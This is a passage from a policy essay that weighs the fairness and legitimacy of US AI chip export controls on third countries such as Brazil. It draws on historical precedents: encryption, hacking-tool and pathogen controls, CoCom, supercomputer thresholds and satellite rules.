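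Gupta and Reddie's proposed alternative could also be hard on small developers. Anyone who wanted to deploy or export advanced capabilities would have to show that those capabilities didn't materially increase risk, whatever the size of the model. A lab with a single GPU and a specialised chemistry model would fall below any compute threshold today, but it might have to go through testing under their system. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could favour those with privileged access to it.

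### The small are exempt, and everyone is safer

Defenders of compute rules can reply that a high threshold protects small developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a small number of firms build frontier systems, so a government can concentrate on them. He doubts that the protection will last, because a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, and he would prefer to regulate the largest companies directly. For now, the reply is a good one for academics and start-ups. But a high threshold doesn't help the São Paulo company, which needs a licence for its chips whether or not anyone uses them for a large training run.

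A defender could also say that Brazilians gain from the rule even if they lose some chips, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. Brazil's economy produces roughly $2 trillion a year. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost it a full year's output, and going without the chips costs it $200 million a year. Brazil would then gain more than it lost if the rule lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Nobody knows how much the rule would lower that chance, but someone who takes the danger seriously could easily believe the reduction is larger than that.

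This is the best argument for asking uninvolved countries to bear some of the cost, but it justifies the $200 million cost of restricting Brazil only if the reduction in risk comes from that restriction. If nearly all the benefit comes from keeping chips out of China, and Brazil isn't a smuggling route, Brazilians would be just as safe if their country weren't restricted.

Making beneficiaries pay also means charging people for a benefit they never asked for. This is a standard objection, which Page calls "forced benefit". It carries less weight when the benefit is survival, which almost everyone wants, than when it is American technological leadership. A rule motivated by rivalry, like the November 2026 one, might still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but its defenders would have to show that it does.

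### Why unfair doesn't mean illegitimate

A passport fee takes a larger share of a cleaner's income than of a banker's. That is a little unfair, but few people think the government therefore loses its right to issue passports. If every unfair rule were illegitimate, hardly any law would be legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls accepted that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks an arrangement can also be just but illegitimate, if a government imposes it in a way that it has no right to.

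Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for separating legitimacy from justice. The first is that people disagree so much about justice that they could never agree to support any institution if it had to be fully just. In climate politics, for example, India has used fairness to defend its right to grow, and Donald Trump used it to defend leaving the Paris Agreement. The second is that making the world more just takes effective institutions, which can't work if people withdraw their support at every injustice.

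The passport comparison works well for a developer in California. If its reporting costs are a bit too high, it can lobby the legislature, go to court or vote for someone else, and it may benefit from the next law. The São Paulo company has no such prospects in Washington. Citizens put up with some unfair laws partly because the political system gives them other chances to win, and the company isn't part of that system. An unfair burden therefore damages a rule's legitimacy more when it falls on foreigners.

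### What would tip the balance

Unfairness does the most damage to a rule's legitimacy when officials could easily have avoided it. If BIS has evidence that smugglers use Brazil, the licence requirement may be the best way to stop them. Without such evidence, or if inspections would catch the same smugglers, the requirement burdens honest Brazilian companies for very little benefit.

It also matters whether those bearing an unfair share of the costs had a chance to object, and BIS began requiring licences before it took comments. Comments that arrive after the licences start can only improve a later version of the rule. Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting comment procedures for international bodies, as part of officials' broader duty to justify their policies in public and give critics a timely chance to respond. Rich governments can get a hearing by other means, as the UAE did, but governments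 with less to invest have less to bargain with.

Review from outside the department would make up for some of this. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes export-control decisions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Constitutional challenges are still possible. A company refused a licence can appeal, but the appeal goes to a senior official in the Commerce Department, the same department that refused it.

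Security officials have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since publishing what they know about a smuggling ring would warn the smugglers. But outsiders then have to take the rule's benefits on trust. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer who is right to be suspicious when the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car, even if the car is fine.

A rule that distributes costs unfairly is more suspect if its safety argument seems to hide a commercial one. Most laws have mixed motives, so a commercial motive alone doesn't make a rule illegitimate. It matters if it explains parts of the rule that the official reason can't. Security partly explains the exemption for companies with American headquarters. The decision to allow H200 sales to China and collect a quarter of the price is harder to explain on security grounds. Gupta and Reddie think that because officials had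 never defined the danger, they could reverse themselves without any particular evidence. Officials may also have concluded that China would soon have similar chips anyway, but they would have to show this to the people who have borne the policy's costs.

Buchanan and Keohane treat their conditions as cumulative, so a rule that fails one has a weaker claim to legitimacy, and a rule that fails several may have none. They also think an institution can be legitimate despite serious faults in an emergency, when the alternative is bad enough and nothing else would work, provided it is able and willing to correct those faults. A chip rule that was the only way to prevent a catastrophe could therefore be very unfair to Brazil and still be legitimate.

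On this standard, a reporting rule for the largest training runs has a strong claim to legitimacy, because the burden is small and the companies that bear it have votes, lobbyists and courts. The chip rule's claim to legitimate authority over Brazil is much weaker, unless BIS can show that the restriction there prevents serious harm. If the chip rule is legitimate but flawed, Brazil should press for changes and avoid undermining it in the meantime. If it is illegitimate, Brazil does nothing wrong by helping its companies buy Chinese chips, though it would still have its own reasons to stop a smuggler.

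## Did burdens on users and researchers weaken earlier technology controls?

The United States has also tried to control strong encryption, hacking tools and dangerous pathogens, and each time part of the burden fell on people who had done nothing wrong. The encryption controls mostly collapsed. The hacking-tool controls took effect years late and in a narrower form. The pathogen rules have survived, although they probably burdened individual researchers more than the other two did. The loudest objections in these three cases came from American companies and scientists, whereas controls on computers, satellites and nuclear technology mainly caused disputes between governments.

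### Weak encryption for foreigners

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition. The State Department would generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only if its encryption keys had 40 bits or fewer. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, a 128-bit one for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

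A 40-bit key gave little protection. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used about 120 workstations to break the encryption on a message from the weaker browser in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

Foreign users bore most of the risk from weak encryption, but many Americans were exposed too, because the browser's strong version was enough of a nuisance to get that they settled for the weak one. Lotus gave foreign users of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but each message also carried 24 of those bits in a form that the National Security Agency (NSA) could read, which left the agency only 40 to guess. Members of the Swedish parliament were among the customers.

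In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given telephones strong encryption while letting the police listen. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could have combined the halves. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and keep the encryption. Nobody was required to buy the chip and few people did. The plan ended within about three years.

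Researchers objected instead to limits on what they could publish. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge agreed with him that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional.

Officials relaxed the controls in steps. At the end of 1996, Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. Bernstein still needed a licence, and his lawsuit now had to target the Commerce Department.

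The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) substantially loosened encryption controls in January 2000 with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Programmers could post open-source code online if they emailed the bureau its web address, a step the bureau expected to take five minutes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), foreign employees of American computer companies also no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States.

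### What brought the encryption controls down?

Software companies said the controls cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Reed Smith (2000), a law firm, summarised their complaint as the rules came out, saying that the government was restricting fairly weak products that buyers could easily get from foreign suppliers. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University provided good evidence for this. It found 805 foreign products with encryption, from 35 countries, including at least 167 that used strong methods.

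American code also reached other countries. The controls didn't cover printed books, so the makers of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, published its source code on paper. In 1997 about 70 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

How much money companies lost is much less certain. A computer-industry group had warned of losses of up to $60 billion by 2000, while a National Research Council committee thought in 1996 that a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum for the affected market. Companies had lobbied for years because they wanted foreign customers, and the official paperwork figures don't measure the sales they lost. The Bureau of Export Administration expected its new rule to save 211 hours of form-filling a year, worth about $33,000 at the lawyer's rate that Commerce used in 2024.

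Bernstein's lawsuit is a rival explanation, and the dates fit. An appeals court panel ruled for him in May 1999, and the White House announced its new policy that September. However, the court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling was not final. The lawsuit probably helps to explain the generous treatment of open-source code, which was close to what Bernstein wanted. It doesn't explain why the government freed the sale of finished products. By then more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and they were listening to the industry. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) listed 19 comments on the January rule, mostly from companies and trade associations. The list includes Microsoft, IBM and Citigroup but no universities.

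The bureau's next changes also suggest that competition mattered more than fairness. Companies had told the bureau they feared the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and a few other countries, and the bureau promised that American exporters wouldn't lose out. In October 2000 it eased exports to the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, in another set of *Revisions to Encryption Items*. It kept the restrictions on Cuba and Iran, although students there arguably had more reason than a German bank to complain of unfair treatment. Still, privacy campaigners and software companies wanted much the same thing, and it's impossible to know whether either group would have won alone.

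### A cost that outlived the rule

Web servers had to work with the weak foreign browsers, so many supported export-grade encryption and kept doing so long after the law changed. In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on these servers. An attacker on the same network, in a café for example, alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, which a faulty browser accepts. This type of key needs many more bits to be secure than Netscape's message keys did. With about $100 of rented computing power, the attacker can work out the matching secret key and then read or change the traffic between browser and server.

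More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, and the researchers used the NSA's website in their demonstration. Two months later another team published Logjam, which uses a similar technique against a different method of agreeing on keys. Many servers relied on the same 512-bit prime, and after a week of computation on it, the team could break individual connections in about a minute.

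Americans were as exposed to these attacks as anyone else. The discoveries came 15 years too late to influence the relaxation of 2000, but they are relevant to the current debate over chips. Nvidia's David Reber objected that kill switches would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He was defending his company's interests, but the same thing had already happened with encryption.

### A hacking rule that caught the defenders

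The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control and then write their own rules to do so. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, it added hacking tools to its list. The members defined "intrusion software" roughly as programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run commands. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and commanding these programs, and the technical knowledge for developing them, but not the programs themselves.

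In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), that proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally have refused licences for tools with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. The draft also controlled private research on how to exploit flaws, but export law doesn't cover published information.

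An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's router could have published a working attack for everyone, including criminals, without a licence. But she might have needed a licence to explain the attack privately to the company so that it could fix the router first. Companies might also have needed licences to discuss flaws with their own foreign staff, because of the deemed-export rules. Google said it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

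BIS estimated that a licence application would take 58 minutes, but said the impact of the rule as a whole was "unknown". It wasn't legally required to consult on the rule, because military and foreign affairs are exempt. It published a draft anyway, and asked companies how many licences they would need and whether the rule would make it harder to protect their networks.

The American draft received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), many commenters complained that the definitions were too broad, that the licences would burden legitimate work, and that the draft "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked strong, clear protection for researchers. In September 2015, HP pulled out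 of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the rules, and in December, 125 members of the House wrote to the White House about the American draft.

The United States dropped the draft and renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 they agreed to aim the controls more narrowly at tools that command and control intrusion software. They exempted knowledge shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and products that only provide basic software updates. The American rule followed in October 2021, with an exception that allows exports to most countries without a licence. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows someone will use the tool to break into a system without the owner's permission. The rule was due to start in January 2022, but Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022)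 reports that BIS postponed it to 7 March. That was more than eight years after the original agreement.

BIS expected the final rule to have a minimal impact, but *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that the exception may help with only a narrow subset of exports because whether it applies depends so much on the facts. A researcher who works alone, without the lawyers a large company can pay, may have to guess whether an export qualifies.

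Researchers could fairly object that the draft burdened them because of what spyware companies did. But the objection that seems to have worked was that the draft would make computers less safe by slowing down the people who fix security flaws. BIS also consulted banks and the agencies that manage the government's cybersecurity, which had their own reasons to want flaws reported quickly. The 2017 exemptions closely match this objection, since they protect the reporting of flaws, while companies still need a licence to sell spyware systems to repressive governments.

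### What the pathogen rules cost

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post. No law prevented him from having them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud because he had faked a laboratory's letterhead. Morse (2015), who helped to lead the committee that designed the government's response, recounts the case in *Pathogen Security*. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received "select agents", the pathogens and toxins listed as most dangerous.

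In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but the official list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had never shipped or received it didn't have to register. Congress then made all holders register and required background checks for everyone with access. It barred some people, including those with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, unless those citizens were US permanent residents.

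According to the Federal Register (2002), at least 1,653 organisations had listed agents, and officials expected 817 to register under the health department's rule. They estimated that the forms and records would take a small laboratory about 13 hours a year, not counting transfers. Physical security would cost far more. *Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reported that each institution would have to spend $23,400 to $730,400 in the first year.

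Some of that money came out of research budgets. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20 per cent said the rules were affecting their collaborations. The rules also had apparently unintended effects on patients' samples. The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* described how John Galgiani, who was trying to explain an epidemic of valley fever in Arizona, lost his supply of samples because laboratories found the transport rules so burdensome that they destroyed the samples instead of sending them to him.

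For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people in universities, companies and public health laboratories. Interviewees described institutions that had stopped supporting select agent research because of the cost of security and staff vetting, and researchers who had moved to unregulated topics. There were too few interviews to show how common this was.

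### Fewer papers for each dollar

The best attempt to measure the damage is a 2010 study by Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, traced who had co-written them, and compared the number of papers with American funding. To estimate what would have happened without the rules, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a disease-causing bacterium that isn't on the list. The rise in cost per paper can be calculated from the main figures in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010).

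| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola research would have followed the same trend without the rules, the increase beyond that trend is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

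That is a big assumption, because *Klebsiella* research didn't go through the same boom. The National Institutes of Health spent about $50 million on biodefence in 2001 and more than $1.5 billion in 2003, and a field that grows so quickly will spend a lot on new buildings and staff before it publishes much. Morse adds that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for, and experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive under any rules. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't match funding to particular papers. The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, overstated the evidence.

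By other measures the field grew. The yearly number of papers rose, more institutions took part, and new researchers arrived, although many didn't stay, a pattern the team didn't find for *Klebsiella*. Co-authorship between American and foreign researchers increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax, though only in research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules can't easily explain that decline, since this research didn't need the samples they cover. The rules very likely made research more expensive, but the study can't show how much of the increase they caused.

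### Why did the pathogen rules survive?

Most researchers seem to have agreed with the purpose of the rules. For *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*, Sutton (2009) emailed 509 leaders of biodefence projects, and 93.4 per cent of the 198 who replied said the government should regulate select agents. Many wanted more specific rules, for example on training, because they were afraid of breaking vague ones by accident. Sutton reports that 64 per cent were highly concerned about accidental violations, while 84 per cent had little concern about being injured or killed by their work. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because she counted the middle answer as high concern for the first question and low concern for the second. The survey also missed people who had already left the field, who may have liked the rules less.

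While the government was making these researchers' work harder, it was also giving them much more money, so a scientist who resented the background checks might still have had a larger grant. Bernstein and Netscape got nothing comparable from the encryption controls. The rules on these researchers also didn't cause a large industry to lose foreign sales to competitors with looser rules.

Officials softened the rules in places. They exempted 350 organisations that did only diagnostic work from most requirements, and phased in the rest between February and November 2003 to avoid disrupting research. Later, government advisers objected that the same controls applied to every agent on the list, however dangerous. In 2010 President Obama ordered a separate category for the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel picked 13. This reform also tightened some rules, because laboratories with those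 13 agents had to add physical barriers and assess whether their staff were trustworthy.

Fear probably mattered most. The anthrax letters had killed people, and in 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with the bacterium for years. After that, politicians had little to gain by relaxing the rules. Officials have since proposed further requirements in the Federal Register (2024), and GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists several bills and an executive order from 2025 to tighten control of risky pathogen research.

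It's harder to argue that the rules survived because they clearly worked. Morse notes that laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but perhaps nobody wanted to steal anything. Many select agents also occur in nature, where someone with a little training can collect them. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker already had authorised access.

The number of people approved to work under the rules fell by about a third between 2012 and 2024. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, there were 230 organisations and 8,902 people. Some of this decline may come from changes to the list or from projects that had finished, but it also fits what Berger and colleagues heard about institutions giving up the work. People who can move to another subject don't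 need to fight a rule, so a burden can drive many of them away without visible opposition.

### Are chips more like code or like germs?

Three American cases suggest where compute rules are vulnerable, though they can't prove which of these causes matters most. The encryption controls were hard to sustain because anyone with one copy of a program could make a million more, whereas smuggling one H100 into China yields only one chip. Buyers in the 1990s could also choose among hundreds of foreign encryption products, while very few companies make advanced AI chips. If Chinese chips become good enough for most buyers abroad, Nvidia will be able to make the argument that worked for the software industry.

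Model weights are much more like encryption software, since anyone can copy them once they are public. BIS seems to have recognised this, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights.

Bernstein could also rely on the American constitution's protection of speech, which doesn't cover buying a processor. But an American academic could challenge a ban on publishing research, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, on much the same grounds.

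The researchers who objected to the hacking rule could show that it would obstruct the work it was supposed to protect. Academics who study AI safety could make a similar case if a compute rule took away their chips. That would be hard to argue now, because high prices cause most of their chip shortage and reporting thresholds are far above anything they can afford to train. They would have a much stronger case against the treaty's approval process for mid-sized training runs.

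Chips are physically more like pathogens, which a government can also register, inspect and trace. This comparison suggests that American researchers might accept heavy burdens from domestic compute rules if they believed in the purpose and got some funding in return. But the anthrax letters built support for pathogen rules, and no AI disaster has yet done the same for compute rules. A data-centre company in Malaysia also gets no American grants to make up for the business it loses.

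Pathogens may also be getting harder to control as physical objects. Companies can now make DNA to order, so people can send a dangerous sequence as a computer file. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, notes that the select agent rules cover whole genomes but not shorter sequences that could still be dangerous. Better algorithms weaken chip controls in a similar way, because people can copy algorithms as easily as they copied PGP.

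## Did unequal treatment of countries weaken earlier technology controls?

Unlike a researcher or a small web host, a government that resents a technology control can order its companies to ignore the rule, pay for a domestic substitute, or leave the agreement behind the control. Controls on computers, satellites and nuclear technology treated countries very unequally, and governments objected to all of them, but hardly any left the agreements. More often they bought from other suppliers or enforced the rules half-heartedly, and much of the time they complained but complied.

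### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950, when the United States and six Western European countries agreed to keep strategic goods away from the Communist bloc. Canada, West Germany, Japan and most other NATO members joined within four years. The members never signed a treaty, and CoCom had no power to punish anyone. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement". Members kept lists of embargoed goods and met every week in Paris to consider exceptions, which any member could block.

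The United States had more influence in CoCom than its single veto gave it. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study by a research agency of the US Congress, puts American aid to Western Europe in 1949 at almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Under a 1951 law, countries that shipped embargoed goods to the East risked losing American aid, though no president ever cut it off. By the 1970s the aid had shrunk and the threat had lost its force, but West German and French officials still told the agency that CoCom was useful.

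Members of CoCom, the group that coordinated Western export controls, had complaints about it. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. French officials suspected that countries blocked a rival's sale until they could offer the same product themselves. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) reports that a US National Academies panel later looked for signs that the United States did this and found none.

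West German officials also warned that CoCom might fall apart if it treated China better than the Soviet Union. Members approved faster handling of requests to sell to China in 1985, but CoCom lasted until 1994, when they closed it because the Cold War was over. Every member could sell to China, and favoring it over the Soviet Union caused much less trouble than inequality among the members themselves.

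### The pipeline dispute

When Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Western European companies were supplying compressors for a gas pipeline from Siberia, and the compressors needed rotors that General Electric had patented (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences, even for contracts they had already signed.

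Nephew (2019), in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, explains why this caused so much anger. Reagan had refused to bring back an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, so he seemed to be protecting American farmers while asking European engineers to give up work. A similar case had arisen in 1981, when Japan's prime minister agreed, at Reagan's request, to stop Komatsu from selling pipe-laying machines to the Soviets. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to make the same export.

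European companies wanted to keep their American business and began to comply, but their governments stopped them. Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that it was wrong for one very powerful nation to prevent companies from fulfilling existing contracts. Britain, Italy and West Germany ordered their companies to go ahead, and France threatened to requisition the factory of an American subsidiary, Dresser France. In late August a French freighter left Le Havre for the Soviet port of Riga with three compressors on board (newspaper report, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.*).

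The United States then cut off trade with the companies involved. This also hurt their American business partners, and members of Congress began considering legislation to reverse it. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. European companies signed another $1.5 billion of Soviet contracts in the six months after the dispute.

This is the clearest case of allies breaking a control they found unfair, but they also disagreed with its purpose. They had seen no proof that Moscow had ordered the Polish crackdown, and they wanted the gas. They could also defy Washington because the compressors were in European factories. By contrast, Malaysia's government could tell local companies to ignore the November 2026 chip rule, but it couldn't make Nvidia ship them chips.

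CoCom came through the dispute well. In the next few years its members admitted Spain, updated their control lists and settled a ten-year argument about computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. The National Academies panel attributed this to a shared belief that Soviet purchases of advanced Western technology were a military threat. Although the allies often disagreed about what to control, they had no serious disagreement over the principle of having controls.

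### What stricter American rules cost

The United States also required foreign companies to ask its permission before they resold many American goods, even to buyers in other allied countries. Officials and businesspeople in every country the panel visited objected strongly because they saw the rule as a sign of mistrust and an insult to their countries' sovereignty. The panel thought their "intensity of feeling" was out of proportion to the burden they bore.

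The burden was light partly because many companies ignored the rule. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that independent foreign companies made only 10 per cent of the applications to re-export American goods, while American companies and their foreign affiliates made the rest. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce the rule, so the extra American control had little effect outside American companies. This didn't necessarily help the Soviets, because goods on CoCom's shared list still needed a licence from the local government.

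The same panel commissioned the best-known estimate of what the controls cost the United States. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, Finan put the cost for 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to Communist countries only $1.4 billion. The rest came from paperwork, refused licences, lost profits and reduced spending on research. Finan compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country ran identical controls, so his figure is the cost of being stricter than the allies, not of having controls at all.

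The figure is rough. Most of it is lost revenue, which overstates the harm because a company that loses a sale also saves the cost of making the goods. But Finan also left out long-term effects, such as customers who switch suppliers and never come back. The panel printed the estimate but stressed that its recommendations didn't depend on that number. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office oversaw export controls, denounced the report and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

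A change in the rules for scientific instruments gives firmer evidence. In April 1984 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for about half the categories of instruments that had needed one, and late that year it reimposed controls on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, the panel's analysts found that exports had risen to about 7 per cent above their expected level by the third quarter of 1984 but were 12 per cent below it a year later. Many customers could evidently get similar instruments elsewhere.

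In the panel's survey, small American exporters' applications for sales to non-Communist countries took 25 per cent longer than those of large exporters. Officials were also two and a half times as likely to refuse the small exporters' applications.

### The Toshiba affair

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the equipment to control them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, the first four machines were two storeys high and cost $17.4 million. The sellers told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model that CoCom allowed.

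The US Senate voted 92 to 5 in June 1987 to ban imports from Toshiba. *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that American companies then lobbied against the ban because they would have lost business too. The Reagan administration also opposed it, arguing in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the real problem was weak export control in allied countries and that their governments had to fix it. Congress settled in 1988 for narrower penalties, including a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine itself.

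Nothing suggests that Toshiba Machine acted out of resentment at American rules. Japanese companies admitted paying little attention to the security side of trade, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and the ministry had only 40 people to inspect export licences. It raised the number to 62 after the affair and planned to have 103 the following year. By September 1987, Norway's government was also about to put a stricter export control law to parliament, according to the statement in the Reagan Library.

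In 1988, CoCom's members sensibly combined tighter enforcement with a shorter list of controlled goods (reported at the time in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). The United States had already indicated that it would let the Soviets buy most ordinary 16-bit personal computers. The National Academies panel had recommended a shorter list in 1987, because many members thought the existing one was too long to enforce and officials and companies had become lax about it.

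### When the desktop became a supercomputer

Supercomputer controls are the closest precedent for today's chip thresholds. In the 1990s the United States measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS adjusted for bit length, counting a 32-bit operation as two thirds of a 64-bit one.

In 1995 President Clinton sorted the world into four tiers, a forerunner of the AI Diffusion Rule's three. Close allies could buy any computer without a licence. The third tier had about 50 countries, among them India, Israel, China and Russia. Their civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and their military buyers above 2,000. The government then had to keep raising the limits:

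| Year announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1995 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 7,000 | 1 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The limit doubled about every 16 months on average. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the restrictions on third-tier countries, and Apple promoted this with a television advert showing the computer surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster far more powerful than any single machine they were allowed to import.

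The law made it hard to keep the limits up to date. From 1997, Congress required a 180-day wait before an increase in one of the key limits took effect. At the pace in the table, the right limit would have risen by another 30 per cent in that time. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

The pressure for higher limits came mainly from American manufacturers, who didn't want to apply for licences to sell office servers. Third-tier countries benefited without having to persuade anyone that the limits were unfair, but only because officials kept raising them. Each increase also gave military buyers in those countries access to better machines.

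### India builds its own

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy supercomputers from the American company Cray, for weather forecasting and for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials feared that India would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. After long negotiations, they refused the sale to the institute but approved a supercomputer for weather forecasting, less powerful than the one India had wanted and with strict conditions on its use.

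The Indian government responded in 1988 by founding a research centre, C-DAC, to build an Indian supercomputer. C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It used many modest processors in parallel instead of a few very fast ones, and the largest version could perform about a billion operations a second. India later sold a few PARAM machines abroad.

PARAM, often cited as proof that refusing to sell technology backfires, did give India a group of engineers who could design supercomputers, and it weakened the American position in later negotiations. But although India built its own replacement for the Cray, it still relied on foreign chips. The processors in the PARAM 8000 came from Inmos, a British company whose products India could still buy. In 2018 India's weather forecasters bought Crays again, and PARAM Siddhi-AI, which C-DAC launched in 2020, runs on Nvidia GPUs.

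In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade China's largest supercomputer. A year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China. The restriction can't have been the main reason China developed its own processors, because that line was already years old, but it may have persuaded officials to rely on them sooner.

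If India tried this again today, it would have trouble finding a supplier like Inmos. The main alternatives to American AI chips are Chinese, and India has its own reasons not to depend on China.

### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American companies helped investigate, and a congressional committee later concluded that their advice could have improved Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999. Congress was mainly worried about China, but the stricter licensing also applied to sales to allies.

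Canada hired an American company, Orbital Sciences, to build the main body of its Radarsat-2 satellite, but gave the work to an Italian company instead because of difficulties with American export licences. In France, Alcatel Space (later part of Thales Alenia Space) began offering communications satellites with no parts on the US munitions list. It sold them to Chinese operators, and China launched several on its own rockets from 2005.

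American companies lost some business, but how much is disputed. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. By another, it fell from 83 per cent before the rule change to about 50 per cent afterwards. These estimates can't both describe the same market, and the answer depends on whether people count exports, orders or revenue. The first comparison also starts four years before the rule changed.

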